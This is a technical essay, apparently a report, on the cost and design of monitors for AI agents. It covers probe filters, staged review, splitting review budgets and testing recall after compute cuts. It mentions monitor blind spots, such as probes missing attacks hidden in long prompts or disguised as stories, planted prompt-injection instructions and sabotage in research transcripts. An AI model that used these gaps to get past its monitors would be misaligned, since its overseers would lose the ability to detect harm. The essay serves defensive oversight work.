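Caching the transcript just for the reasoning stage raises the average cost to 5.1 cents, because the operator would pay the storage surcharge on every action and get the discount on only 8.5% of them. Caching saves money when the next action's check can reuse the transcript too. If 20,000 tokens are already stored and the latest action adds 1,000, the filter costs 0.45 cents. Two-stage review would cost 0.51 cents, saving almost half of the 0.95 cents that reasoning about every action would cost.

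An agent also waits less, because more than 90% of the harmless actions that reach the filter run after the filter outputs a single token, with no delay for reasoning.

### Filters that read the agent's activations

A filter would need much less compute if it didn't have to read the transcript separately. As a language model processes text, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that turns these numbers into a suspicion score. The agent's model already calculates its activations to choose the next action, so the probe adds almost no compute.

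In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. When the first check uses so little compute, the average compute per action is nearly e × c₂, the share of actions escalated times the compute of a full review. Escalating 8% of actions therefore takes about 8% as much compute as giving every action the full review. But the probe reads the model's activations, which are available only to whoever runs the model. An operator who rents the agent's model through an interface depends on the provider to read them.

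Probes are usually less accurate than good text monitors at strict thresholds. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The probe caught far more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates would be too high for a monitor working alone, but a filter can run at them if the next stage uses little enough compute.

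In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes and text monitors on the same harmful and harmless responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. They set each threshold to give 1% false positives on one set of examples and measured the results on new ones. One probe and one specially trained text monitor each caught 92.8% of the harmful responses, but the probe flagged 6.8% of the harmless ones and the text monitor only 0.2%. Used as a filter for that text monitor, the probe would cut its workload by about 93%, and the two together could catch at most 92.8% of the harmful responses.

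The probe's false positive rate was nearly seven times what its threshold was meant to give. A probe working alone would therefore raise nearly seven times as many false alarms as intended. When the probe is used as a filter, those false alarms instead trigger compute-heavy reviews, so an operator should plan for more escalations than the test data suggest.

McKenzie and colleagues also combined probes with language models. They ranked conversations by the probe's score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reviewed only 40% of the conversations this way, the combination did as well as the model alone reviewing all of them. However, half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the doubtful cases lay in the middle of the ranking. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the middle is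 full of obviously harmless actions, and the operator should send the highest-scoring actions to the language model instead.

### Probes in use at Anthropic and Google

The table compares four versions of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers from *Constitutional Classifiers++* and shows how much compute a probe can save. The "exchange classifier" reads each response together with the prompt. The two-stage version runs a smaller language model before such a classifier, and the production version replaces the smaller model with a probe. A serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

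| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, small model first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production, probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The two-stage version used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from newer models and better software, leaving a factor of about 1.8 from staging. Staging could not save much more because the small model used a third as much compute as the large one and ran on all traffic. With only 10% of traffic escalated, the small model used 77% of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute, and the probe escalated only 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports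 that the extra compute is about 1% of what the protected model uses, down from 23.7% for the previous generation.

The jailbreak counts are too small to show that the system that uses the least compute is also the most robust. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the previous generation, attackers would find about four serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have about a one-in-eight chance of finding one or none.

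The production system also keeps the probe's score after escalating a case. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's corrected more mistakes. A second model was preferable to repeated checks earlier for the same reason, but here the second opinion takes almost no compute.

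In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses Google's probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent on about 8% of prompts, its weighted error rate was lower than that of either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending on 8% of average-length prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt, so the lower figure must come from sending on fewer or shorter prompts.

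*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle within a single probe. The probe first calculates a weighted sum, then adds terms that combine several activations only if the result is unclear. This performed about as well as calculating every term each time. Because a simple probe already uses so little compute, an operator would gain more from any reduction in the number of cases sent to a language model than from the saving within the probe.

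A poorly designed probe can miss nearly every attack hidden in a long input. Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts, often close to a million tokens. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of them, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part in the average. Their chosen probe, which used the highest average from any ten-token window, missed 3.0%, while Flash missed 6.1%. But when a model disguised shorter attacks as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. If the chosen probe were used as a filter at the same threshold, many of those disguised attacks would never reach a model that could have recognised them.

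### Probes on agents

Most of this evidence comes from conversations, and the results for agents are less encouraging. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on a small agent that had just read a tool result containing a planted instruction. The probes had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction, and the agent attempted each case ten times. One probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Other versions, set to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% and 20.0%.

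A filter can have an area under the curve of 0.92 and still have a recall of zero. Suppose every harmful action scores higher than 92% of harmless ones and lower than the other 8%, which gives an area of 0.92. If the filter escalates the top 5% of actions, it passes no harmful ones to the next monitor, so none are caught however good that monitor is. If it escalates the top 10%, it passes on all of them.

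Gao's test was small, and in two tests that didn't involve agents, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting. Still, an operator who wants to use a probe to filter an agent's actions should measure the probe's recall on that agent's transcripts, at the share of actions the operator can escalate.

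## Splitting a fixed budget between more reviews and deeper ones

An operator who can't review every action thoroughly has to decide how many to review and how thoroughly to review each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI output, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If 1,000 reports need half an hour each and the reviewers have 100 hours, they can read a fifth of the reports properly or give each report six minutes. Errors get through either way, and the inequality doesn't show which choice lets more through.

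Reducing V is a third option. Bańka and Chudziak suggest limiting the length of AI-written documents when nobody can check more of their claims. An operator who can't reduce the number of actions needs to know how quickly recall rises with the compute used for each review. The best split also depends on whether the operator wants to catch harmful actions or estimate how common they are.

### Recall per unit of cost

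Suppose the operator picks actions at random and has a budget B. If one review costs c, the budget pays for B / c reviews. With N actions in total, the expected share of harmful actions that the monitor catches is

(B / N) × R(c) / c

where R(c) is the recall of a review that costs c, at a fixed false positive rate. B and N are the same at every depth, so the operator catches the most harm by choosing the depth with the highest R(c) / c, or recall per unit of cost. Once the budget covers every action, there is nothing left to add to coverage, and the operator should spend the surplus on depth.

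In this example with invented figures, a fleet takes 1 million actions, and the operator has 1 million units of compute to spend on reviewing them and can choose among three kinds of review.

| Review | Cost in units | Recall | Actions reviewed | Share of harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 60% | 1,000,000 | 60% |
| Medium | 3 | 80% | 333,000 | 27% |
| Deep | 10 | 92% | 100,000 | 9% |

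The deep review is the most accurate on any single action, but an operator who used it would catch less than a sixth as many harmful actions as one who used the quick review.

With a larger budget, the operator can compare how much recall each increase in depth adds per unit of compute. Going from quick to medium takes 2 more units and adds 20 points of recall, or 10 points per unit. Going from medium to deep takes 7 more units and adds 12 points, or 1.7 points per unit. The operator should therefore upgrade every action to medium before upgrading any to deep. With 5 million units, medium reviews of everything use 3 million, and the other 2 million are enough to upgrade about 29% of the actions to deep reviews. This mix catches about 83% of the harm, compared with 74% for a mix of quick and deep reviews that uses the same compute.

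| Budget in units | Best use | Share of harm caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | Quick review of half the actions | 30% |
| 1 million | Quick review of all | 60% |
| 2 million | Quick review of half, medium review of half | 70% |
| 3 million | Medium review of all | 80% |
| 5 million | Medium review of 71%, deep review of 29% | 83% |
| 10 million | Deep review of all | 92% |

Halving the budget from 10 million units to 5 million lowers recall by 9 points, while halving it from 1 million to 0.5 million lowers recall by 30.

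Some review depths are never worth using, because a mix of quicker and deeper reviews would catch more harmful actions with the same total compute. For example, if the medium review caught only 65% of harmful actions, the operator could catch 67% by giving seven ninths of the actions a quick review and two ninths a deep one.

Rablen (2012), in *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, reached a similar result for tax audits. In his model, a tax authority with a fixed budget can audit more people or audit each one more thoroughly. He assumes that each further hour of an audit finds less undeclared tax than the one before. If the budget is too small to persuade anyone to pay voluntarily, the authority collects the most by auditing everyone, even if each audit is brief.

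When audits do deter people, the split that collects the most money differs from the one that makes people most honest. In Rablen's model, a brief audit finds only part of the undeclared tax, and the fine applies only to that part. If the fine is twice the tax and the audit finds 40% of it, the cheat pays 80% of what they evaded, which is less than they would have paid by declaring their income. Auditing fewer people more thoroughly would make more people declare their income, but an authority that wants to collect the most money would audit more people less thoroughly.

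A monitor usually catches a harmful action completely or not at all. Rablen notes that in this case better audits have the same effect on compliance as an equivalent increase in the chance of an audit, provided people correctly combine the chance of being audited with the chance of being caught if audited. An agent that did so would respond only to coverage times recall, so the split that catches the most harm would also deter the most.

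### One long review or several short ones

An operator with spare budget can spend it on one longer review or on several separate ones. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compares the two options for human auditors. Two 30-minute reports by different people scored a combined 31.6% on identifying the major mechanisms of sabotage, while one 60-minute report scored 18.4%. Three 30-minute reports combined scored 39.0%, while one 90-minute report scored 25.2%.

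The comparison favours the short reports because it credits each group with its best diagnosis, which only someone who already knew the answer could pick out. It also leaves out the time spent writing reports. All the auditors knew they had 90 minutes, so their first 30 may differ from a true half-hour audit. An operator who flags an action whenever any of several checks flags it would get a similar benefit, but also every check's false alarms.

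*VStress* (2026) reports that an extra check by an AI verifier is useful only if it adds information that the other checks lack. The same is true of the repeated votes described earlier.

### The fixed cost of reading

Even the shallowest review uses a fixed amount of compute, because the monitor has to read its input. When the budget is too small to review everything, a deeper review is worth the extra compute only if it raises recall by a larger percentage than it raises the compute used per review.

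Suppose a monitor has 60% recall when it answers in 10 tokens and 80% when it reasons for 500, an increase of a third. If it reads 20,000 tokens per review at the Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier, reasoning raises the cost of each review by 12%, from 4.01 cents to 4.5 cents. The operator should pay for the reasoning, even though the budget then covers fewer actions. If the monitor reads only 500 tokens, reasoning raises the cost more than fivefold, from 0.11 cents to 0.6 cents. The operator would then catch more by skipping the reasoning and reviewing more actions.

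Repeated checks look less expensive when the monitor can produce several verdicts from one reading. The cost formula in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes the cost of reading once, plus the cost of writing each verdict. By this formula, five verdicts of 500 tokens each on the 20,000-token input would cost 6.5 cents, compared with 22.5 cents for five separate reviews at full price. The benchmark averages five verdicts for the models its researchers ran themselves, but uses only one for the two models they rented, because the provider doesn't return several at once.

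The same benchmark plots each monitor's recall against its cost per transcript. An operator who can review only some of the transcripts can find the best review depth by drawing a line from the point of zero cost and zero recall to each monitor. The steepest line leads to the monitor with the most recall per unit of cost.

### The cost of false alarms

Each review can also raise a false alarm. If the review itself uses c of the budget, clearing a false alarm uses a, and the false positive rate is f, then each review uses about c + f × a in total.

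Suppose a quick review costs half a cent, and clearing a false alarm takes a person five minutes at $60 an hour. Each false alarm then costs $5, as much as 1,000 quick reviews. The table shows the share of harm caught when a budget of 1 million units covers both the reviews and the false alarms. Recall in the last row comes from the bell-curve formula, which predicts 30%, 53% and 74% for the three reviews at the stricter threshold.

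| What the budget pays for | Quick | Medium | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only, 1% false positive rate | 60% | 27% | 9% |
| Reviews and false alarms, 1% rate | 5.5% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Reviews and false alarms, 0.1% rate | 15% | 13% | 7% |

At the 1% rate, people's time makes up most of the cost, and the medium review becomes the best choice. But the operator gains much more by raising the threshold. The quick review then leads again, though by too little to rely on, because the formula is approximate. The operator should compare combinations of depth and threshold instead of settling the depth first. When a false alarm only makes the agent retry, as in Claude Code's auto mode, a is close to zero and the first row is the better guide.

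### When quick reviews miss almost everything

Rablen's result depends on his assumption that the first hours of an audit find the most. That assumption doesn't hold for some kinds of harm. A quick look at the renamed password list from earlier, for instance, shows only an ordinary upload.

Suppose the quick review catches 2% of such subtle harm and the deep review catches 60%, and each uses as much compute as before. A budget of 1 million units covers either quick reviews of everything, which catch 2% of the harm, or deep reviews of a random tenth, which catch 6%. The deep review uses ten times as much compute but is thirty times as likely to catch harm in the cases it covers, so the operator should accept low coverage.

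Most fleets probably have both kinds of harm. If half the harmful actions are obvious and half are subtle, the recall figures from the first example imply that quick reviews of everything catch 31% of them and deep reviews of a tenth catch 7.6%. An operator who compared only the total number caught would choose quick reviews and miss 98% of the subtle harm. Deep reviews would be better only if each subtle case mattered at least 13 times as much as an obvious one. That could easily be true if the obvious cases are deleted temporary files and the subtle ones are leaked passwords, so the operator has to decide how much each kind of harm matters before comparing review depths.

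The test set matters for the same reason. If nearly all its harmful examples are obvious, the quick review will have the highest recall per unit of compute on the test, no matter how many harmful cases the monitor misses in use.

### Deep reviews where harm is likely

So far the operator has picked actions at random. Now suppose a tenth of the actions, such as those that delete files or contact outside servers, account for 90% of the harm, and a simple rule can identify them. With the first example's recall figures, deep reviews of those 100,000 actions use 1 million units and catch about 83% of all harm (90% × 92%), compared with 60% for quick reviews of everything. They catch 54% of the subtle harm, compared with 2% for quick reviews.

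Selecting the actions also uses compute. A rule that looks only at the type of command uses almost none. If selection used a tenth of a unit per action, it would add 100,000 units to the total. If it required a quick review of every action, the operator would be running two-stage review, and the compute formula given earlier would apply.

The upgrade method works here too, once the operator multiplies each gain in recall by the share of harm in the group:

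| Next step | Extra cost in units | Extra harm caught | Points per 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review of the risky tenth | 100,000 | 54 points | 54 |
| Upgrade the risky tenth to medium | 200,000 | 18 points | 9 |
| Upgrade the risky tenth to deep | 700,000 | 10.8 points | 1.5 |
| Quick review of the other actions | 900,000 | 6 points | 0.7 |

Medium reviews of the riskiest tenth of actions catch 72% of all harm using 300,000 units of compute, more than quick reviews of every action catch using 1 million. Even the last upgrade in review depth, despite its poor return, catches more harm per unit than starting to review the safer actions.

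Deep reviews of the chosen tenth beat quick reviews of everything only if that tenth contains more than 65% of the harm. An operator who estimates this share from past alarms may overestimate it, because a monitor that mostly reviewed deletions will mostly have found harmful deletions. The random reviews of safer actions described earlier would help correct the estimate.

### Estimating how often harm occurs

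An operator may also want to know how common harm is, for example to compare a new agent with the old one. For this purpose, a good split of the budget gives a precise estimate, even if another split would catch more harm.

Survey researchers solved a version of this problem long ago. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, apply the classical solution to household surveys in developing countries. The survey team picks n small areas, called clusters, and interviews m people in each. The total cost is

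C = c₁ × n + c₂ × n × m

where c₁ is the cost of listing the households in a cluster and travelling there, and c₂ is the cost of one interview. The number of interviews per cluster that gives the most precise estimate is approximately

m = √( (c₁ / c₂) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

Here ρ measures how alike people in the same cluster are. It is close to 0 when neighbours are no more alike than strangers, and 1 when they all give the same answer. The team should do more interviews in each cluster if clusters are expensive to reach, and fewer if neighbours are very alike, because each extra interview then adds little new information. In a survey of contraceptive use in Cambodia, reaching a cluster cost ten times as much as an interview and ρ was 0.025, so the best number of interviews per cluster was 20. With the same costs and a ρ of 0.2, it would be 6.

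The formula for m does not include the total budget, so when a survey's budget is halved, the team should visit half as many clusters and do the same number of interviews in each. An operator who wants only an estimate should likewise respond to a budget cut by reviewing fewer actions at the same depth.

For a monitor, each action can be treated as a cluster and each check of it as an interview. At the cached prices used earlier, the first check of a 20,000-token transcript costs 5.5 cents and the next two cost 0.7 cents each. That works out to 4.8 cents for each new action plus 0.7 cents for each check, so c₁ / c₂ is about 7. If the correlation between repeated checks is 0.75, roughly what the results of Kwok and colleagues imply, the best number of checks per action is 1.5. The operator should therefore check each action once or twice and spend the rest of the budget on other actions.

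If the cluster is a session and each check covers a different action in it, the results will probably be less alike. With a ρ of 0.1, it would be worth checking about eight actions per session.

Studies of human ratings also tend to favour rating more items over rating each item more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares rankings based on one rating for each of n documents with rankings based on two ratings for each of n/2 documents. The single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings.

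Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Forest vs Tree*, where they simulated thousands of ways to split a rating budget using data on subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. Rating more items was better for testing whether a model matched the majority view, but using more raters per item, often over ten, was better for capturing the range of opinion (Korn and Welty, 2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*). The majority-view result is the closer match for most monitoring, because whether a command deleted someone else's files is a question of fact. The result on range of opinion could matter for borderline cases, such as an agent that does slightly more than the user asked.

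### Combining quick and deep reviews in one estimate

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to combine a cheap rater with an expensive one. The cheap rater scores every item, the expensive one scores a random share of them, and the differences between the two correct the cheap rater's average. The best share to send to the expensive rater is

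p = √( (c_cheap / c_expensive) × E / (V − E) )

where E is the cheap rater's average squared error compared with the expensive one, and V is the variance of the expensive rater's scores. If E is close to V or above it, the cheap rater doesn't help, and the whole budget should go to the expensive one.

One test used two raters to estimate how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. The more compute-intensive rater took the majority of ten verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the other was a small model trained to predict those verdicts. A version of the method that sent the most uncertain cases to the Gemini rater reached the target precision with about 40% of the budget that the Gemini rater needed alone.

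Quick reviews are much less useful when harm is rare. With 100 harmful actions among a million, V is about 0.0001. A quick review with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about 10,000 actions, so E is about 0.01, a hundred times V. Using its verdicts directly as scores would make the estimate worse.

The operator can still use the quick verdicts to choose which actions get deep reviews. Angelopoulos and colleagues select each item with a probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. The quick review in the first example flags about 10,060 actions, of which 60 are harmful, and misses 40 harmful actions among the other 990,000. Harm is therefore about 150 times as common among the flagged actions, so under this rule the operator should give them deep reviews at about 12 times the rate of the others. An operator who only wanted to catch harm would instead review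 all the flagged actions before any of the rest.

Without some targeting of this kind, an operator would need about 960,000 random reviews to estimate the rate of a harm that occurs in one of every 10,000 cases to within 20%, even with a monitor that made no mistakes.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a targeted system that has run at Pinterest for over a year. Each day it estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given rule. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from another model, and a language model labels the selected items. The system weights each item by one divided by its chance of selection, so oversampling risky items doesn't inflate the estimate. For the same number of labels, sampling with the risk score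 found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

Targeting high-risk items too heavily makes an estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying the chance of selection by the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but multiplying it by the score's fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This is probably because violations with low scores then almost never enter the sample, and the few that do carry very large weights. Someone who only wanted to catch violations would not have this reason to limit targeting.

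More reviews can't fix an estimate that consists mostly of false alarms, as it easily can when harm is rare. For a labelling model with recall r and false positive rate f, Dobi and colleagues can correct the estimate with a standard formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the usual fleet, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 1.0089% of actions, and the formula would give the true rate of harm, 0.01%. But if the false positive rate were 1.01% and the operator still assumed 1%, the corrected estimate would be about 0.021%, more than twice the true rate. Measuring a false positive rate that precisely would take millions of labelled harmless actions. An operator who wants to estimate rare harm therefore needs reviews that raise very few false alarms, which may mean making each review deeper.

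Operators can learn where deep reviews will help an estimate most while the reviews are under way. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) simulated 2,000 human checks of AI answers to 100 questions. Spreading the checks evenly left the error 36.4% above the lowest possible. A method that learned during the study which questions needed the most correction came within 3.4%.

### An experiment in which deeper audits gave worse estimates

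*DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice between more reviews and deeper ones on AI-written programs for computer-aided design (CAD). Each program draws a part, such as a mounting bracket, and should still work when someone changes the part's dimensions. An audit makes a number of these changes and checks whether the part still comes out right. The goal is to estimate how often a model's programs fail after such a change.

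Five models each wrote five programs for each of 72 design tasks. The researchers applied 16 edits to every program, which gave 28,800 results. They used 24 tasks to measure costs and variances. On the other 48, they compared the estimates that smaller audits would have produced with the result of the full audit.

An estimate based on q tasks, g programs per task and k edits per program has a variance of

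σ_T² / q + σ_G² / (q × g) + (1/k − 1/16) × σ_E² / (q × g)

The three σ² terms measure how much the failure rate varies between tasks, between programs for the same task, and between edits of the same program. More edits per program shrink only the last term, which disappears with all 16 edits.

The researchers set a budget of 1,024 units, where one edit uses 1 unit, a new task uses 2, and a new program uses between 1 and 32 depending on the model. For each number of edits, they used the separate set of tasks to choose the number of programs per task, then covered as many tasks as the budget allowed. The table shows the squared error of the estimate, multiplied by the budget.

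| Model | Cost of one program | Error with 4 edits | Error with 8 edits | Error with 16 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0.305 | 0.310 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 0.718 | 0.653 | 0.508 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 1.288 | 0.773 | 0.538 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 2.403 | 1.336 | 0.843 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, increasing the edits per program from 4 to 16 removed all the uncertainty about each audited program but cut the number of programs audited from 184 to 48. The error of the overall estimate rose by 69%. Part of that rise comes from the test itself, which had only 48 tasks, and the 16-edit audit left about 11% of its budget unused. Adjusting for the unused budget would still leave a rise of about 50%.

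Gemini 3.1 Pro's error instead fell by 58%. Each of its programs uses 16 units of the budget before anyone audits it, so making four times as many edits raised the total per task only from 22 units to 34. The number of programs fell from 46 to 30, but the better information about each one more than made up for the loss. A monitor that has to read a long transcript before its first check is in a similar position.

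Yang, Xie and colleagues used the costs and variances from the separate set of tasks to predict whether more edits would help, and they were right in nine of ten comparisons. In a second experiment with 48 tasks of other kinds, they were right in all ten.

Finding the best combination of tasks, programs and edits was harder. In the first experiment, making all 16 edits gave an average error of 0.471 across the five models. Choosing a combination separately for each model raised the error to 0.502, and choosing one for all the models together raised it to 0.533. In the second experiment, the best fixed depth was 10 edits, with an error of 0.742. Choosing a combination for each model lowered the error to 0.701, and a version based on a smaller trial that also balanced the types of edit lowered it to 0.667.

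These figures exclude the cost of the trials needed to choose the combinations. In the first experiment, a small trial cost between 28% and 77% of the audit budget, depending on the model, and a full trial cost two to nearly six times the budget. An operator would have to reuse the results over several audits to recover that money. For a single estimate, it makes more sense to try two or three fixed depths on existing records and keep the best.

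The experiment measured average failure rates, so it doesn't show that deeper audits catch fewer faults in the programs they cover. Failures were also common, and expert reviewers found them in 9% to 48% of edits. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, a trial of similar size would probably contain too few harmful actions to measure the variances.

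## Checking that a cut has not made the monitor blind

Operators can easily count a monitor's false alarms, because each one reaches a person or stops an agent. Misses don't appear in the alarm log, so the log can't show whether a monitor misses more after its compute is cut. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a filter used in turning fifteen years of Taiwanese national examinations into test questions for language models. The filter removed 6,113 questions that depended on a missing picture. The team checked for questions that the filter had wrongly deleted and considered the missing-picture problem solved. A later review of all 148 subjects found another 2,180 unusable questions, most of which also depended on missing pictures.

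To find misses before they cause damage, the operator can run the monitor at both the old and new settings on actions already known to be harmful. That test covers only the kinds of harm someone thought to include, so some live actions also need thorough review after the change.

### Building the test cases

The harmful cases should match real traffic in length, difficulty and kind of harm. The monitor's past alarms are convenient but unsuitable because they contain only harm that the old setting caught, so the old setting's recall on them is necessarily 100%. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) describes a similar bias in medicine. Early studies of breast MRI relied on the few cases that doctors had sent for biopsy, and the method's reputation for false alarms lasted a couple of decades.

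Real harm is rare, so most of the harmful test cases will have to be planted. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes inserting failures of different severity into real coding sessions, which keeps the length and clutter of the transcripts realistic.

Planting an opportunity for harm doesn't guarantee that the agent will take it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes monitors that look for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. When the researchers planted answers, the agents often ignored them and did the work honestly, sometimes failing the task, so the monitors had nothing to detect in those transcripts. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, the monitors caught almost every case, but few real agents would be so obvious.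 Someone therefore has to read each planted case to confirm that the harm is there and that the agent doesn't announce it.

Harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones are useful too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes 1,644 transcripts in which an agent receives a harmful request and refuses it. A monitor that flags these transcripts is reacting to the request rather than to the agent's actions.

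### Three judges in Taiwan

Huang and colleagues also needed to validate newly written questions about everyday life in Taiwan. At first they used three AI judges and accepted a question only if all three approved. When they measured each judge separately, they found that one approved 99% of the questions, another 92% and the third 36%. The first two together could have rejected at most 9% of the questions, so almost all the rejections depended on the third. Dropping the first two would have changed few of the panel's decisions.

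Approval rates can't show whether the third judge was right to reject so much. The team therefore tested ten candidate judges on questions into which it had planted wrong answer keys, facts unsupported by the source and malformed answer options. Every competent candidate caught every defect. The candidates disagreed only on subjective matters, such as whether a question was interesting. A judge that had passed this test then checked 2,939 questions against their sources and rejected 256.

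Planted defects this easy can expose a judge that approves nearly everything, but they can't rank the good judges. They would also be a poor test of a budget cut, because a somewhat weaker monitor might still catch them all. The operator should make the defects hard enough that the monitor misses some of them even before the cut.

### Setting both thresholds

The operator next runs both settings on the same recent traffic and sets each threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless actions. This traffic needs very little labelling, because only about one in 10,000 random actions from the example fleet is harmful, while a 1% false positive rate would produce about 100 flags in a sample of that size. At a rate of 0.1% there would be only ten flags, so a person should read them and remove any that caught a harmful action. Ten flags also give only a rough estimate of the false positive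 rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Measuring a 0.1% rate to within about a fifth takes 100,000 actions.

The operator should fix both thresholds before looking at the results on harmful cases. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves guarantees about how much a filter misses, which similarly require choosing the filter before seeing the audit's labels.

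Operators need to treat missing verdicts the same way under both settings. Until October 2026, Huang and colleagues scored models on their public leaderboard by guessing a model's answer from its text whenever it didn't follow the required format. As a result, a model that followed the format in 6% of its answers ranked two places above one that followed it in 95%. A monitor with shortened reasoning could similarly look more accurate than it is if the operator counted its missing verdicts as flags on harmful cases but left them out when measuring false alarms.

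### How many harmful cases the test needs

Suppose the cut lowers recall from r₁ to r₂, and the operator tests each setting on its own set of harmful cases. The number of cases needed per setting is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 cases per setting, or 1,360 in all. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 200 per setting, while detecting a fall to 88% takes about 3,800.

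Running both settings on the same cases requires fewer, because neither setting can get an easier set by luck. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, only the cases on which the two settings disagree carry information about which is better. If they disagree on a share d of the cases, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − (r₁ − r₂)²) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The table applies this to the same fall from 90% to 85%.

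| Caught only by the old setting | Caught only by the new setting | Harmful cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 150 |
| 7% | 2% | about 275 |
| 10% | 5% | about 460 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | about 680 |

Even when the two settings' mistakes are unrelated, as in the last row, testing both settings on the same cases means the operator has to build 680 cases instead of 1,360.

Two settings of one monitor will usually share many mistakes, so the number of cases needed should be lower. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared testing two models on the same questions with testing them on separate questions, using 40 pairs of language models that had answered the same questions. Sharing questions reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. At that ratio, the monitor test would need about 320 cases. Kotawala also warns that three of five common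 formulas and calculators give half the correct number if the user applies a standard correction for shared questions to their output.

In a small test, the operator can count the disagreements between the settings. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that a result needs at least six, all in the same direction, to be significant at the 5% level. If the settings were equally good, six disagreements would all go the same way 3% of the time, and five would do so 6% of the time. On a set of 52 actions, such as Anthropic's set of overeager actions, six new misses would lower the catch rate by 11.5 percentage points, and no smaller drop could be significant.

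### When the monitor misses nothing

If a monitor catches all n harmful cases in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A monitor that catches all of 300 cases could still miss up to about 1% of harmful actions. If only 20 of those cases were data leaks, it could miss up to about 14% of leaks.

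The rule assumes that the cases are independent. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if every repeat of a scenario turns out the same way, the limit is about 4%.

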